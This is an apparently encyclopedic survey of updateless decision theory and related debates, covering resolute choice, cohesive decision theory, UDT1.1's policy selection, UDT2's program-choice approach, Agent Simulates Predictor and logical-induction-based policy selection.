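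Philosophers were debating whether a rational disposition can lead to irrational acts long before MacAskill's essay. Derek Parfit used the phrase "rational irrationality" for cases where it is rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, and he held that the resulting acts are still irrational. MacAskill agrees but thinks the phrase is misleading, because it is the act that is irrational, not the disposition. Gauthier argued instead, in *Morals by Agreement*, that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

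In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, an agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even if one of the steps looks worse than the alternatives when the time comes. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that a rational agent can do this. Some appeal to the rationality of not reconsidering, and others to the rationality of following a beneficial procedure for deliberating, even when it leads to a choice that goes against one's preferences. An agent that had planned to take the left box could resolutely take it, but one that had never thought about Omega's boxes would have no plan to carry out.

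Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) does without the earlier plan. It responds to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who held that a decision theory isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. In one of their cases, which has no predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Taking any given piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece.

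Eve would be fine if she could bind herself to stop after, say, the hundredth piece. Meacham replies that this is a different problem, and doing well in it doesn't excuse the theory for doing badly in the original. There are also theories that would let her stop without binding herself. His example is cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do. The agent evaluates each comprehensive strategy, CS, which assigns an act to every decision problem, by its cohesive expected utility:

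CoEU(CS) = Σ *ic*(*w* : CS) × *iu*(*w*), summed over every possible world *w*.

Here *iu*(*w*) is the utility the agent initially gave to world *w*, and *ic*(*w* : CS) is its initial probability for *w* on the supposition that it follows the strategy. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present situation. It needs no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. The initial probabilities correspond to UDT's prior. Because the ones the agent actually started with seem arbitrary, Meacham suggests instead using the ones it ought to have if it had no evidence.

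Unlike UDT, the theory doesn't treat the agent as a program that may run in several places. It has evidential and causal versions, which interpret the supposition in the formula differently. The evidential version takes the left box, but the causal version takes the right one if it treats Omega's prediction as beyond the agent's influence. On that assumption, whatever the chance *p* that the bomb is there, being ready to take the left box has an expected cost of $1 billion × *p*, compared with only $100 × *p* for the right one. As with the mugging, then, judging by the prior doesn't by itself lead an agent to take the box with the bomb.

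Meacham also considers the complaint that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current probabilities, not its initial ones. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by the current probabilities, he says, the complaint assumes what it is supposed to prove. He judges a theory by whether its recommendations are intuitively correct, so the bomb is a serious problem for him, since most people find taking the right-hand box intuitively correct. He admits that his theory has other odd results. In one example, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going, as if she had committed to that strategy, even though she will probably drink once she is there.

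In an essay posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum on July 8, 2026, Schmied proposes a compromise between the two sides. Both sides agree that it can help to commit oneself in advance, for example to refusing blackmailers. Schmied therefore suggests making one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this the "great commitment", and "commitment theory" is the study of what it covers. He says the theory gives the same recommendations as FDT, but someone who takes the left box can admit that the act is irrational and do it out of loyalty to their past self. Schmied thinks that people can make such a commitment, much as they can resolve to get up early. He says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep it when faced with a live bomb.

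His proposal supplies the actual commitment that was missing. But a causal reasoner who makes it, like a causal agent that rewrites itself, has no reason to extend it to predictions made before then. Schmied replies that nobody has been predicting humans in enough detail for this to matter. That answer is good for humans but weaker for AI systems, since someone may have a copy of their earlier code.

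Schmied himself doesn't consider this the best account. He thinks the full view depends on metaphysical claims, which he defends in a series of posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*. Dai objected for a different reason in the discussion under Schmied's essay. He didn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational while there might still be a more elegant account on which people should always do what is rational.

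### A theory of rational action or a design

If UDT is a theory of rational action, it competes with CDT and EDT over what the agent facing the bomb should do, and a single convincing counterexample could refute it. If it instead describes the agent one would want to be or build, the bomb hardly matters, since it adds a quadrillionth of a dollar to the expected cost of a policy that saves almost $100. A causal theorist could build a UDT agent without giving up CDT. Dai's original post fits the second reading well, because in it he asks what an AI's decision algorithm should be. His reply to Schmied shows that he hopes UDT is also a theory of rational action.

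Even as a design, UDT isn't always the best choice. MacAskill points out that the best decision procedure for an agent depends on the world it lives in. For example, parents in a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake should hope their daughter follows some other theory. Real minds also have limited time, and he thinks they do best with rough rules that look nothing like the standard theories. UDT can partly deal with hostile worlds by giving them weight in the prior, as it does with the predictor that rewards people for refusing Omega. That doesn't help against someone who punishes agents for using UDT, no matter what they choose.

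*Coherent Care* argues against settling the dispute by saying that the two kinds of theory answer different questions. It holds that an agent is essentially a collection of related decisions with a continuing purpose, so it is a mistake to treat a decision problem as a single point of decision. This helps explain why an agent would want its decisions to fit together. It is a less persuasive reason for the agent to die to keep them that way when it will never face another prediction and taking the right box would only mean an afternoon of cleaning.

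The dispute matters little in practice to someone designing an agent before Omega makes its prediction, since even a designer who follows causal decision theory would want the agent to be ready to take the left box. It matters a great deal to an agent already looking at the bomb, or to a designer who starts work after Omega has made its prediction.

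## Two numbered copies and the step to whole policies

In February 2010, Dai published a case in which UDT1's separate choices of output don't form the best overall plan. He had assumed they would, since each instance of the algorithm considers how its own output is linked to the others'.

Omega copies an agent and numbers the two copies 1 and 2. It tells each copy its number and asks it to choose option A or B without talking to the other copy. Each copy gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

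Some readers replied that the puzzle was easy and explained how they would solve it. Dai agreed that it was easy, but he wanted to know whether an algorithm could find the answer just by considering the logical links between its own instances.

### Choosing one output at a time

In UDT1's terms, one world program calls S twice, once with input "1" and once with input "2". The agent values the outcome at 20 if the outputs differ and 0 if they match. To compare A with B, the copy with input "1" has to work out what its own output implies about the other copy's output.

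Suppose that if copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 does too. By symmetry, if copy 1 chooses B, so does copy 2. Both options are then worth 0, so copy 1 has no reason to prefer either.

Now suppose that if copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B. By symmetry, if copy 1 chooses B, copy 2 chooses A. Both options are worth $20, so copy 1 is indifferent again and might as well take A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so the pair earns nothing, although each copy expected it to earn $20.

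Treating the other copy's choice as independent doesn't help either. If copy 2 chooses A with probability *q* whatever copy 1 does, A is worth $20(1 − *q*) to copy 1 and B is worth $20*q*. Nothing in the problem favors A over B, so *q* is 1/2 and both options are worth $10. If the copies could toss coins, their combined winnings would average $10, half of what is available.

The copies here need to do different things, unlike the copies in the prisoner's dilemma, where identical reasoning was an advantage because both needed to do the same thing. The only difference between the copies here is their numbers.

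### Choosing a whole policy

In Dai's repair, UDT1.1, the agent chooses a policy before considering its input. With two possible inputs and two possible outputs, there are four policies. The agent works out how the worlds would run under each policy it could be following and picks the best one. It then looks up the output that policy assigns to the input it received.

| Policy | Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Combined payoff |
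|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | A | A | $0 |
| *f*₂ | B | B | $0 |
| *f*₃ | A | B | $20 |
| *f*₄ | B | A | $20 |

*f*₃ and *f*₄ still tie, but the tie is harmless if both copies break it the same way. For example, if both take whichever policy comes first in the list, they pick *f*₃, so copy 1 outputs A and copy 2 outputs B. A shared tie-breaking rule made the copies choose the same option under UDT1, but under UDT1.1 it makes them choose the same policy, which assigns them different options.

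The rule must not depend on the input, however. If copy 1 settled on *f*₃ and copy 2 on *f*₄, both would output A and get nothing. (UDT2 also solves the case, by choosing a program instead of a mapping.)

McAllister's note gives both versions in the same notation.

| | UDT1 | UDT1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Each output Y | Each input-output mapping *f* |
| Expected utility | EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E) | EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E) |
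| Output on input X | The Y with the highest EU | *f*\*(X), where *f*\* is the mapping with the highest EU |

The histories E, the world programs and the utility function U stay the same. The mathematical intuition M now takes two arguments instead of three, and gives the probability that the worlds would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented the whole mapping *f*. The designer also has to specify the set of mappings the algorithm might be implementing. The sum does not depend on X, so an agent that remembers *f*\* never has to repeat the calculation.

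The change makes M's task much easier in the numbered-copies case. M had to predict the other copy's output under UDT1, whereas in UDT1.1 *f* already specifies both outputs, so M only has to work out the payoff.

The problem can arise without a tie. Demski describes an agent that must choose between a red and a green button, then loses its memory of the choice, hears that this is its second try, and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability *r*, regardless of what it does now, then green is worth 10(1 − *r*) and red is worth 5*r*. A UDT1 agent therefore chooses red if *r* is above 2/3, and may do so both times. UDT1.1 compares the four policies and picks green both times. If the agent received the same input each time, UDT1 would choose green too, because a single output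 would determine both choices.

### Did UDT1 need repairing?

McAllister argued on LessWrong that some UDT1 agents already succeed in Dai's case. The formula does not specify M, so he supplied one in which copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will output B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will output A. Copy 1 therefore expects 20 from A and 0 from B, while copy 2 expects the reverse. Copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and they receive the money.

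Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had started from the right answer and written it into M. A suitable M can produce any recommendation, good or bad, so the question was how a general method of mathematical reasoning would arrive at such beliefs.

McAllister then tried to reach this result without assuming the answer. He required M to predict with certainty what would follow from each output. Its predictions had to be correct for the output the agent actually chose, and for the case where someone changed one copy's output and left the other's alone. Checking the cases, he found that only two versions of M met all three conditions. In one, the first copy chooses A and the second chooses B, and in the other the choices are swapped. Both versions win, and a designer could pick between them with an arbitrary rule.

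Nesov objected to the first condition. Nothing in the problem determines which of the two versions is right, so he thought a reasonable M should be uncertain. He added that M is supposed to be a general algorithm, and a designer can't choose its conclusions separately for each game.

McAllister doubted that his conditions would be enough in general, and Demski's button example shows that they aren't. Suppose M is certain that the agent presses red on both tries. On either try, M correctly predicts $5 for red and nothing for a switch to green. M meets all three conditions, but the agent still gets only half the money. McAllister was right that Dai's formula allows a UDT1 agent that wins with the numbered copies, but UDT1.1 gets the best result in both cases without needing a lucky belief about its other choice.

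Dai was more interested in whether McAllister's approach could handle players who want different things. In his example, two otherwise identical agents get nothing if they choose alike. If they choose differently, one gets 5 and the other gets 4, depending on who chose which option. UDT1.1 can't pick the best policy for the pair, because the two agents rank the policies differently. Dai had already suggested in February, based on the numbered copies, that if logical links don't always produce a good outcome even when everyone has the same goal, they are unlikely to be enough to produce a fair one between agents with different goals.

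### Policies as equilibria

Game theory can also describe the difference. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. One can treat the agent in each situation it might face as a separate player. *UDT1.01*, a series that the LessWrong member Diffractor began in 2024, points out that for an updateless agent all these players have the same utility function. If the agent updated, each player would care only about the worlds consistent with its own observations.

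Even players with the same goal can be stuck in a poor equilibrium. Pressing red both times is one, since changing either choice alone loses $5. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski wrote that UDT1.1 ensures an agent can "hunt stag with itself". In the stag hunt game, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who expects the other to give up does better hunting alone.

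Jessica Taylor proved one half of the connection in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016), for problems in which the agent sees only its current observation and remembers nothing earlier. In these problems, the best overall policy is always locally optimal. That means each act it prescribes is the best by causal reasoning, given the rest of the policy, if the agent weights the states it might be in by how often it expects to be in them (the "SIA" of the title). If another act were better, shifting a little probability to it would raise the value of the whole policy, so the policy couldn't have been the best. But a locally optimal policy may be far from the best.

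Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong member, argued in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (2018) that if all the players in a game have the same utility function, it is an equilibrium for them all to follow UDT, and one that gives them the highest possible expected utility. He concluded that a person could play their part in the best joint plan without proving anything about how the others' minds work. A commenter pointed out that this might go badly if the others were doing something else. Slepnev agreed that his argument justifies assuming the others will follow the plan but doesn't make that assumption unnecessary, and said he kept changing his mind about the idea.

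Slepnev and a commenter also disagreed about what UDT1.1 had fixed. The commenter thought it chose the best of several equilibria, and Slepnev thought it let the agent reach equilibria that UDT1 couldn't. He gave two games for Alice and Bob, who sit in separate rooms with two numbered buttons each. In the first, they win $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Both ways of matching are equilibria, but Slepnev said UDT1 could find the better one.

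In the second, an experimenter tells Alice and Bob which button to press, which may or may not be the same for both. They win $500 each if both obey, $100 each if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. The only equilibrium is for both to obey. But Slepnev had in mind a UDT1 agent that acts on what it can prove. If Alice is told to press button 1, she looks for a proof that everyone given that instruction will win $500 by obeying it. She may not find one, because Bob's instruction may be different, and his response to it would then be a separate decision. UDT1.1 considers the policy "press whichever button you are told to", which covers both of them.

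The commenter replied that obeying looks better anyway, unless Alice thinks that her obedience makes Bob's less likely. That is true if M uses probabilities, as in Dai's formula, because Alice gains by obeying, whatever fixed probability she assigns to Bob's obeying. So the second game is a problem only for the proof-based version, whereas the game with the red and green buttons can also defeat the probability-based one.

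### One agent or several

In their paper on FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares evaluate acts one at a time for ease of exposition. They prefer to choose whole policies, but as far as they could tell, the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents. Soares later repeated that he knew of no other case. He thought much of what people credited to choosing policies, such as an FDT agent's refusal of blackmail, came from not updating.

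Slepnev considered the paper's version a step backward from UDT1.1, and gave three forms of what he regarded as one problem:

- Two people wake up, one in a red room and one in a blue room, and both win $100 if they press different buttons.
- One person wakes up with amnesia in a red room one day and a blue room the next, and wins $100 by pressing different buttons on the two days.
- One person wakes up once, and wins $100 if a predictor concludes that they would have pressed a different button in a room of the other color.

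The last form has only one person making one choice, but they still need a policy such as "A in red, B in blue".

Another commenter devised a case where a predictor estimates how likely the agent is to take act 1 if it learns that a certain fact is false (*p*₀) and if it learns that the fact is true (*p*₁). The agent's utility is *p*₀ − 100(*p*₀ − *p*₁)². Always taking act 1 scores 1 and never taking it scores 0. But an agent that never takes it would score −99 if it switched only when the fact is false, so considering one case at a time gives it no reason to switch.

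Soares accepted that his claim about several agents was wrong as stated. He still thought that choosing policies matters only when winning requires something like a meeting in which several instances of an agent agree, before observing anything, on what each will do. That seems to fit all these examples, although it requires counting versions of the agent that exist only in a prediction as instances.

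### Approximating the best policy

Choosing whole policies takes an enormous amount of computation. Suppose an agent makes one of two possible observations at each of ten steps and has two acts available each time. It might have to act after any of 1,023 histories, so it must compare 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. *UDT1.01* explains that no shortcut works in every environment, because for any policy there could be an environment that rewards only that policy and punishes even the smallest departure from it.

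Diffractor therefore restricts the environments. In the simplest class, how an act in one situation changes the probability of each observation doesn't depend on what the agent would do in other situations. Describing such an environment takes only about four million numbers in the ten-step example. The agent then uses a local rule. Starting from an estimate of its own policy, it takes the act that would raise overall expected utility if taken slightly more often.

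For example, an agent can take 0.5 units of utility or fight a monster, getting 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability, *p*, that the agent fights. Expected utility is 0.5(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/4. The agent's rule is to fight if it thinks it fights less than a quarter of the time, and otherwise to take the 0.5. If its beliefs about itself are accurate, its estimate of *p* should settle near 1/4.

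The rule looks for a policy that no small change would improve, so it can miss the best one. It would keep an agent pressing red if the agent already expected to press red. With the numbered copies, the rule works if their shared estimate has them leaning toward different options. If the estimate has both leaning toward A, both switch to B and get nothing. Diffractor accepts this kind of risk in return for an algorithm that might someday run, and hopes that poor stopping points will be uncommon when there are very many situations to adjust. The *UDT1.01* contents page lists only the first five of ten planned parts, and the algorithm is planned for the eighth.

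The proposal also makes commitments less rigid. In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the agent adds up an act's effects on its future, on its past through predictions, and on worlds it isn't in. It also corrects for mistakes that its earlier self expected it to make. To judge the effects on the past or on other worlds, it uses the beliefs of its most recent self that could still have made a commitment and hadn't yet seen the result. These considerations can be outweighed, so an agent might break a promise it made when one life was at stake if it later finds that keeping it would endanger the world.

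### A plan without an announcement

An agent that expects Omega to copy it could prepare by writing down "A if I am 1, B if I am 2". If a UDT1 agent would otherwise get nothing, the note is worth $20 to it. A UDT1.1 agent doesn't need the note. After the copying, each copy works out the whole plan, including the other's part, and carries out its own, though the agent never announced the plan and may never have thought about it before.

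Demski proves a similar result for self-modification. If payoffs depend only on an agent's outward behavior, any policy that has the agent rewrite itself has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behavior without the rewriting. UDT1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. For UDT1, the proof also has to assume that the agent faces no coordination problem like the one with the buttons, because such a problem could give it an incentive to turn itself into something closer to UDT1.1.

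Demski doesn't find the UDT1.1 result very satisfying, because one enormous calculation settles everything and the agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict. Real agents have to do some of their thinking when a situation arises. The numbered copies can rely on an unannounced plan only because both have time to finish the same calculation.

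## A prisoner's dilemma with unequal thinking time and UDT2

*“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* describes Dai's next problem, in which two UDT1 agents, A and B, play a single prisoner's dilemma. A must move within 10¹⁰⁰ computation steps. B has 3^^^3 steps, which is a tower of powers (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing about 7.6 trillion 3s. Both agents know these limits, and each knows that the other knows them.

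As before, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other agent gets 0. Two UDT1 agents with little thinking time might well cooperate and get 2 each. Because B has so much more thinking time than A, both defect and get 1 each.

### How the extra steps lead to defection

Suppose an agent thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability *m*. Cooperating is then worth 2*m*, and defecting is worth *m* + 3(1 − *m*) = 3 − 2*m*. Cooperating is better if *m* is more than 3/4. Two agents that run the same algorithm could reasonably think *m* is that high when neither has time to work out the other's move in full.

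B's extra time removes this reason to cooperate:

1. B asks its mathematical intuition module, M, what would follow if it cooperated and what would follow if it defected.
2. M looks for proofs about how the game would go, and with so many steps available it is likely to find the most direct one, which is to run A's program until it stops. A has to stop within 10¹⁰⁰ steps, so this always gives a definite answer.
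3. B now knows A's move, and M treats that move as the same whatever B does. Defecting then earns B one point more than cooperating, so B defects.
4. A can't simulate B, but it can follow the argument up to this point. It concludes that B will defect whatever A does, so it defects too and gets 1 instead of 0.

Dai called this the "unintentional simulation" problem. B never decides to simulate A, but M simulates A while answering B's question, and a UDT1 agent doesn't choose how M works. Forbidding M to simulate other players would be a poor solution, since simulating the opponent is an excellent idea in rock-paper-scissors. UDT1.1 has the same problem, because B can compare whole policies and still find that A makes the same move under all of them.

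Ignoring observations doesn't help B either, because B has observed nothing. If the players moved in turn and B saw A cooperate, B's input would be "A cooperated". UDT1 would evaluate B's response using the prior, under which A's move may still depend on how B would respond, so B might well cooperate. But when B instead calculates that A cooperates, UDT1 has no rule that makes M disregard this.

B would therefore benefit from committing to think less. If a device could stop B after 10¹⁰⁰ steps, and A knew about it, B might get 2 instead of 1. B would give up as much as one unit of its payoff for the device, although one of UDT's attractions was that an agent shouldn't need such devices.

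### Program K

Dai thought that a smarter agent in A's position would rewrite itself into a program, K, instead of choosing directly between cooperating and defecting. K simulates the original agents A and B, cooperates if both of them turn into K within a certain time limit, and defects otherwise.

K has to refer to its own code, which a program can do, and it has to finish in time. If the limit is 10⁹⁰ steps, for example, simulating both agents up to the limit takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps plus overhead, which is a tiny part of A's allowance. K only checks whether each agent has turned into K, so it doesn't have to simulate itself running.

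Now suppose B simulates A and proves that A turns into K. These are some of B's options.

| What B does | A's move | B's move | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes K within the limit | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| Becomes K after the limit | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| Becomes a program that always defects | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| Becomes a program that always cooperates | Defect | Cooperate | 0 |

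B does best by becoming K in time. In the original game, B learned A's move from its simulation, so B could treat that move as fixed. Here B learns only which program A will become, and that program's move still depends on what B does. B can no longer get 3 by exploiting A's cooperation, because A cooperates only if B has become K.

A can follow this argument without simulating B. A would get 0 if it always cooperated, because B would defect, and 1 if it always defected. By becoming K, it can expect 2. Becoming K also carries little risk, since K cooperates only when the other player has become K and will cooperate too. If B defects whatever happens, K defects as well and gets 1.

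The agents have to settle on the same program. Suppose A became a version of K with a limit of 10⁹⁰ steps, and B became a version with a limit of 10⁸⁰. Neither version would find that both agents had become that version, so both would defect. B can avoid this if A chooses early enough for B to simulate the choice and copy it within the limit. Otherwise they must reach the same version independently. Dai said only that it seemed plausible that A would choose K.

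### Choosing what to become and when

Dai created UDT2 by making two changes to UDT1 that would let an agent reason this way. The agent chooses among all the programs it could turn itself into, instead of among single outputs or whole policies. It also considers the consequences of the time it spends deciding. He thought an agent would need both changes anyway, to improve itself and to use its computing power efficiently.

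In UDT1, self-modification is one act that an agent might compare with others, such as paying Omega or pressing a button. Every decision in UDT2 is a decision to self-modify, so the agent pays Omega by becoming a program that pays.

Dai sketched an algorithm for this but said it wasn't yet clear how to make the theory precise. M runs continuously and improves its estimates as it goes. From time to time, the agent interrupts it and does the following:

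1. It sets *t* to the time when the current interruption will end.
2. For every program T, it asks M what would follow from the statement "S, on input X, becomes T at time *t*".
3. It uses M's answers to calculate the expected utility of becoming each T.
4. It runs the program with the highest expected utility on its input, and returns T(X).

One of the programs simply lets M run for another period and then asks again. The agent can therefore keep thinking, but only if that looks better than every other option. Written in the notation used for UDT1, the score for each program would be

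EU(T, *t*) = Σ M*ₜ*(X, T, E) × U(E), summed over every E the agent thinks possible.

Here M*ₜ*(X, T, E) is the probability, according to M at time *t*, that the worlds would run as E describes if S became T at that time on input X.

No agent could score every program, since there are infinitely many. There are about 10³⁰ programs of exactly 100 bits alone, so M would need some way to find the promising ones. The agent also has no direct control over what M does between interruptions, and M may still simulate A then. That does no harm if A becomes K, but if A just cooperated, B would exploit A as before.

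### The numbered copies again

UDT2 also solves the case of the two numbered copies, which win money only if they choose different options. Each copy considers becoming the program "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B". If M assigns a higher probability to one copy becoming this program when the other does, the program can be the best choice for both. Each copy then runs it on its own number, so one returns A and the other returns B.

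The copies' similarity hurt them under UDT1, but it helps here because they need to become the same program. A program that swaps A and B would work just as well, so they also have to break the tie in the same way, as under UDT1.1, and whether they do depends on M.

Unlike UDT1.1, UDT2 lets each copy take its number into account when it chooses a program. Dai thought this might make UDT2 a better starting point for bargaining problems.

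### Two predictors with limited time

Dai had already found two cases in which the time an agent spends thinking affects its payoff. He sent them to the mailing list on April 12, 2010, after Nesov wrote that he needed to treat the environment as a function of the agent's strategy, not of its source code. Dai doubted that this was possible in general. To show why, he borrowed a technique that Gary Drescher, another member of the list, used to turn problems with several agents into versions of Newcomb's problem.

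In one case, Omega has simulated the agent for exactly 10¹⁰⁰ steps. It predicts that the agent will take only the closed box if the simulated agent says so within that time, and otherwise predicts that it won't. The real agent then gets 10²⁰⁰ free steps to decide. With the usual amounts of money, the results are as follows.

| Agent's choice | Decides within 10¹⁰⁰ steps | Decides later |
|---|---|---|
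| Takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Two agents can give the same answer, but one gets a million dollars and the other gets nothing because it answered too late. UDT1 compares only outputs, so it has no way to prefer giving the answer sooner. Nothing is deducted for using the extra steps, but an agent that uses more than one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of its allowance has already lost the million.

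In Dai's terms, a UDT2 agent could compare "become a program that takes only the closed box now" with "keep thinking". If it interrupted M every 10⁹⁰ steps, it would have ten billion chances to stop before the cutoff. At the last of these, stopping is worth $1,000,000, and thinking for another period is worth at most $1,000. But being able to stop early helps only if M understands the problem by then, and not if it needs 10¹⁰¹ steps to work out how Omega made its prediction.

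In the other case, Omega shows the agent a million boxes and lets it choose one. Omega has already used 10¹⁰⁰ steps, and any shortcuts it could find, to predict the agent's choice, and has put $1 million in every box except the predicted one. The agent has 10¹⁰⁰ + 10⁵⁰ steps but not the source code of Omega's predictor, so it can't run the prediction and avoid the empty box.

Here the agent benefits from being hard to predict. An agent that sees no difference between the boxes and takes the first one will probably get nothing. Suppose it instead becomes a program that picks a box using the result of a calculation too long for Omega to finish. If Omega can't find a shortcut and has to guess, the agent has a 999,999 in a million chance of getting $1 million, so its expected winnings are $999,999. The agent has only 10⁵⁰ more steps than Omega, a tiny advantage compared with 10¹⁰⁰, but that could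 be enough if the calculation has no shortcut.

Dai concluded that how easily others can predict a computation may matter as much as its output, and he thought many of its other properties might also affect the world. UDT2 takes into account the time spent before the change and what kind of program the agent becomes. But it doesn't choose how M thinks before the change, so a predictor that responded to M's memory use, for example, could cause the same problem.

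### Agent Simulates Predictor

Drescher's Agent Simulates Predictor problem is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor reasons about the agent's program without running it in full, while the agent can simulate the predictor step by step. After doing so, the agent no longer thinks the closed box's contents depend on its choice, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can work this out, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, but might have got $1,000,000 if it couldn't simulate the predictor. The agent is in much the same position as B in the prisoner's dilemma.

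*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents a formal model of the problem, which it credits to Slepnev. The agent follows a version of UDT that searches for proofs. It first looks for a proof that one of its acts would earn $1,001,000, then tries $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0 in turn, and performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. Omega looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the closed box only if it proves that the agent will take that box alone.

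One search uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which is stronger and can prove that PA's theorems are true. The result depends on which player has the stronger axioms and which can search longer.

| Omega searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | Only the closed box | $1,000,000 |
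| ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All PA proofs | Both boxes | $1,000 |

When the agent uses ZFC, it can prove that it takes only the closed box if and only if PA proves that it does. It therefore finds a proof that taking only the closed box would earn $1,000,000. It finds no proof that it could get more, so it takes only that box. PA can prove this by tracing the agent's whole search, so Omega fills the box.

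When the agent uses PA and Omega's search is limited, the agent can trace Omega's search instead. If Omega filled the closed box, the agent would find a PA proof that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000, the first outcome it looks for. If Omega left the box empty, the agent would find a proof that taking both earns $1,000 and no proof of anything better. The agent takes both boxes in either case. ZFC has a short proof of this, so Omega leaves the closed box empty.

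A commenter pointed out that the agent's axioms in this second arrangement don't imply that Omega's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. But the commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking only the closed box would earn nothing rather than $1,000,000.

Dai thought that UDT2 solved Drescher's problem and his own two variants, but he left out the details. In Drescher's problem, before M worked out the prediction, the agent would have to become a program that takes only the closed box. If M worked out the prediction first, becoming a program that takes both boxes would be worth $1,000 more, and the predictor could foresee that choice. Once the agent has become a program that takes only the closed box, it can safely simulate the predictor as long as it ignores the result.

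### Deciding before one knows enough

In 2019, the year Dai said he was unhappy with UDT2, Demski described a general difficulty with it in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. Thinking longer is a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid, but an agent that thinks only briefly may choose badly.

UDT2 lets the agent postpone its choice, but M has to judge early on whether waiting is worthwhile. Demski concluded that M's early beliefs must at least include an accurate idea of how poor they are. Ideally, they would also allow for everything that later thinking might reveal, so that a program chosen early would respond well to it. He knew of no method for producing such beliefs.

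In 2019 Demski considered logical induction the best available theory of logical uncertainty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016), which treats every mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. A reasoner's probability for the statement on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices prevent any efficiently computable trading strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

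Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains the idea with a bookmaker and the digits of pi. If a reasoner kept assigning a probability well away from 1/10 to the claim that a very distant digit is 7, a bookmaker could make money in the long run by betting against it on one digit after another. A logical inductor therefore learns to assign such claims probabilities close to 1/10 until it has time to compute the digits.

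Logical inductors can learn patterns long before they can prove them. Suppose a slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof shows this. An inductor will eventually expect one of these three answers for each new input, well before anyone could run the program on it. M needs this kind of ability so that it can judge what another agent will do without simulating that agent.

But these results concern what happens eventually. For any margin of error, the theorem about such patterns guarantees a day after which the inductor's probabilities stay within that margin, but it sets no limit on how late that day may be. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its beliefs are changed on any finite number of days, and they give the example of setting every probability to 0 on the 23rd day.

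An inductor's early probabilities may even be inconsistent with each other. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, an inductor has not yet learned by day 17 how the word "and" applies to two statements. It gives the second statement a probability of 0.01 but gives the two together a probability of 0.12. The usual way to find the probability of the first statement given the second is to divide 0.12 by 0.01, which yields 1,200%. The paper's definition caps such results at 100%. An agent choosing a program uses conditional probabilities to estimate what would happen if it became T, so such errors could lead it to make a terrible choice.

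### Choosing a policy early and thinking longer afterwards

Demski had already proposed a more definite procedure than UDT2 in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent runs a logical inductor for *n* days but chooses its policy much earlier, on day *f*(*n*), where *f* is a slowly growing function such as the logarithm. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs on day *n* as input and returns an act.

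Day *f*(*n*) may be too early for the inductor to have useful beliefs about a number as large as *n*. The agent therefore estimates how well each policy would do in the same kind of problem for an unspecified number *x* with *f*(*x*) = *f*(*n*). It picks the policy with the highest expected utility and later applies that policy to its more developed beliefs. It occasionally picks a policy at random so that the inductor can learn what the other policies lead to.

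For example, if *f* is the natural logarithm and the inductor will run for ten billion days, the agent chooses its policy on about day 23. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor might make its prediction with beliefs from day 1,000. It can then work out which policy the agent chose on day 23, when the agent didn't yet know what the predictor would do. On day 23, the agent expects the closed box to be full if its policy is to take only that box, so it chooses such a policy. By day ten billion it knows what is in the box, but it still follows its policy and takes only the closed box.

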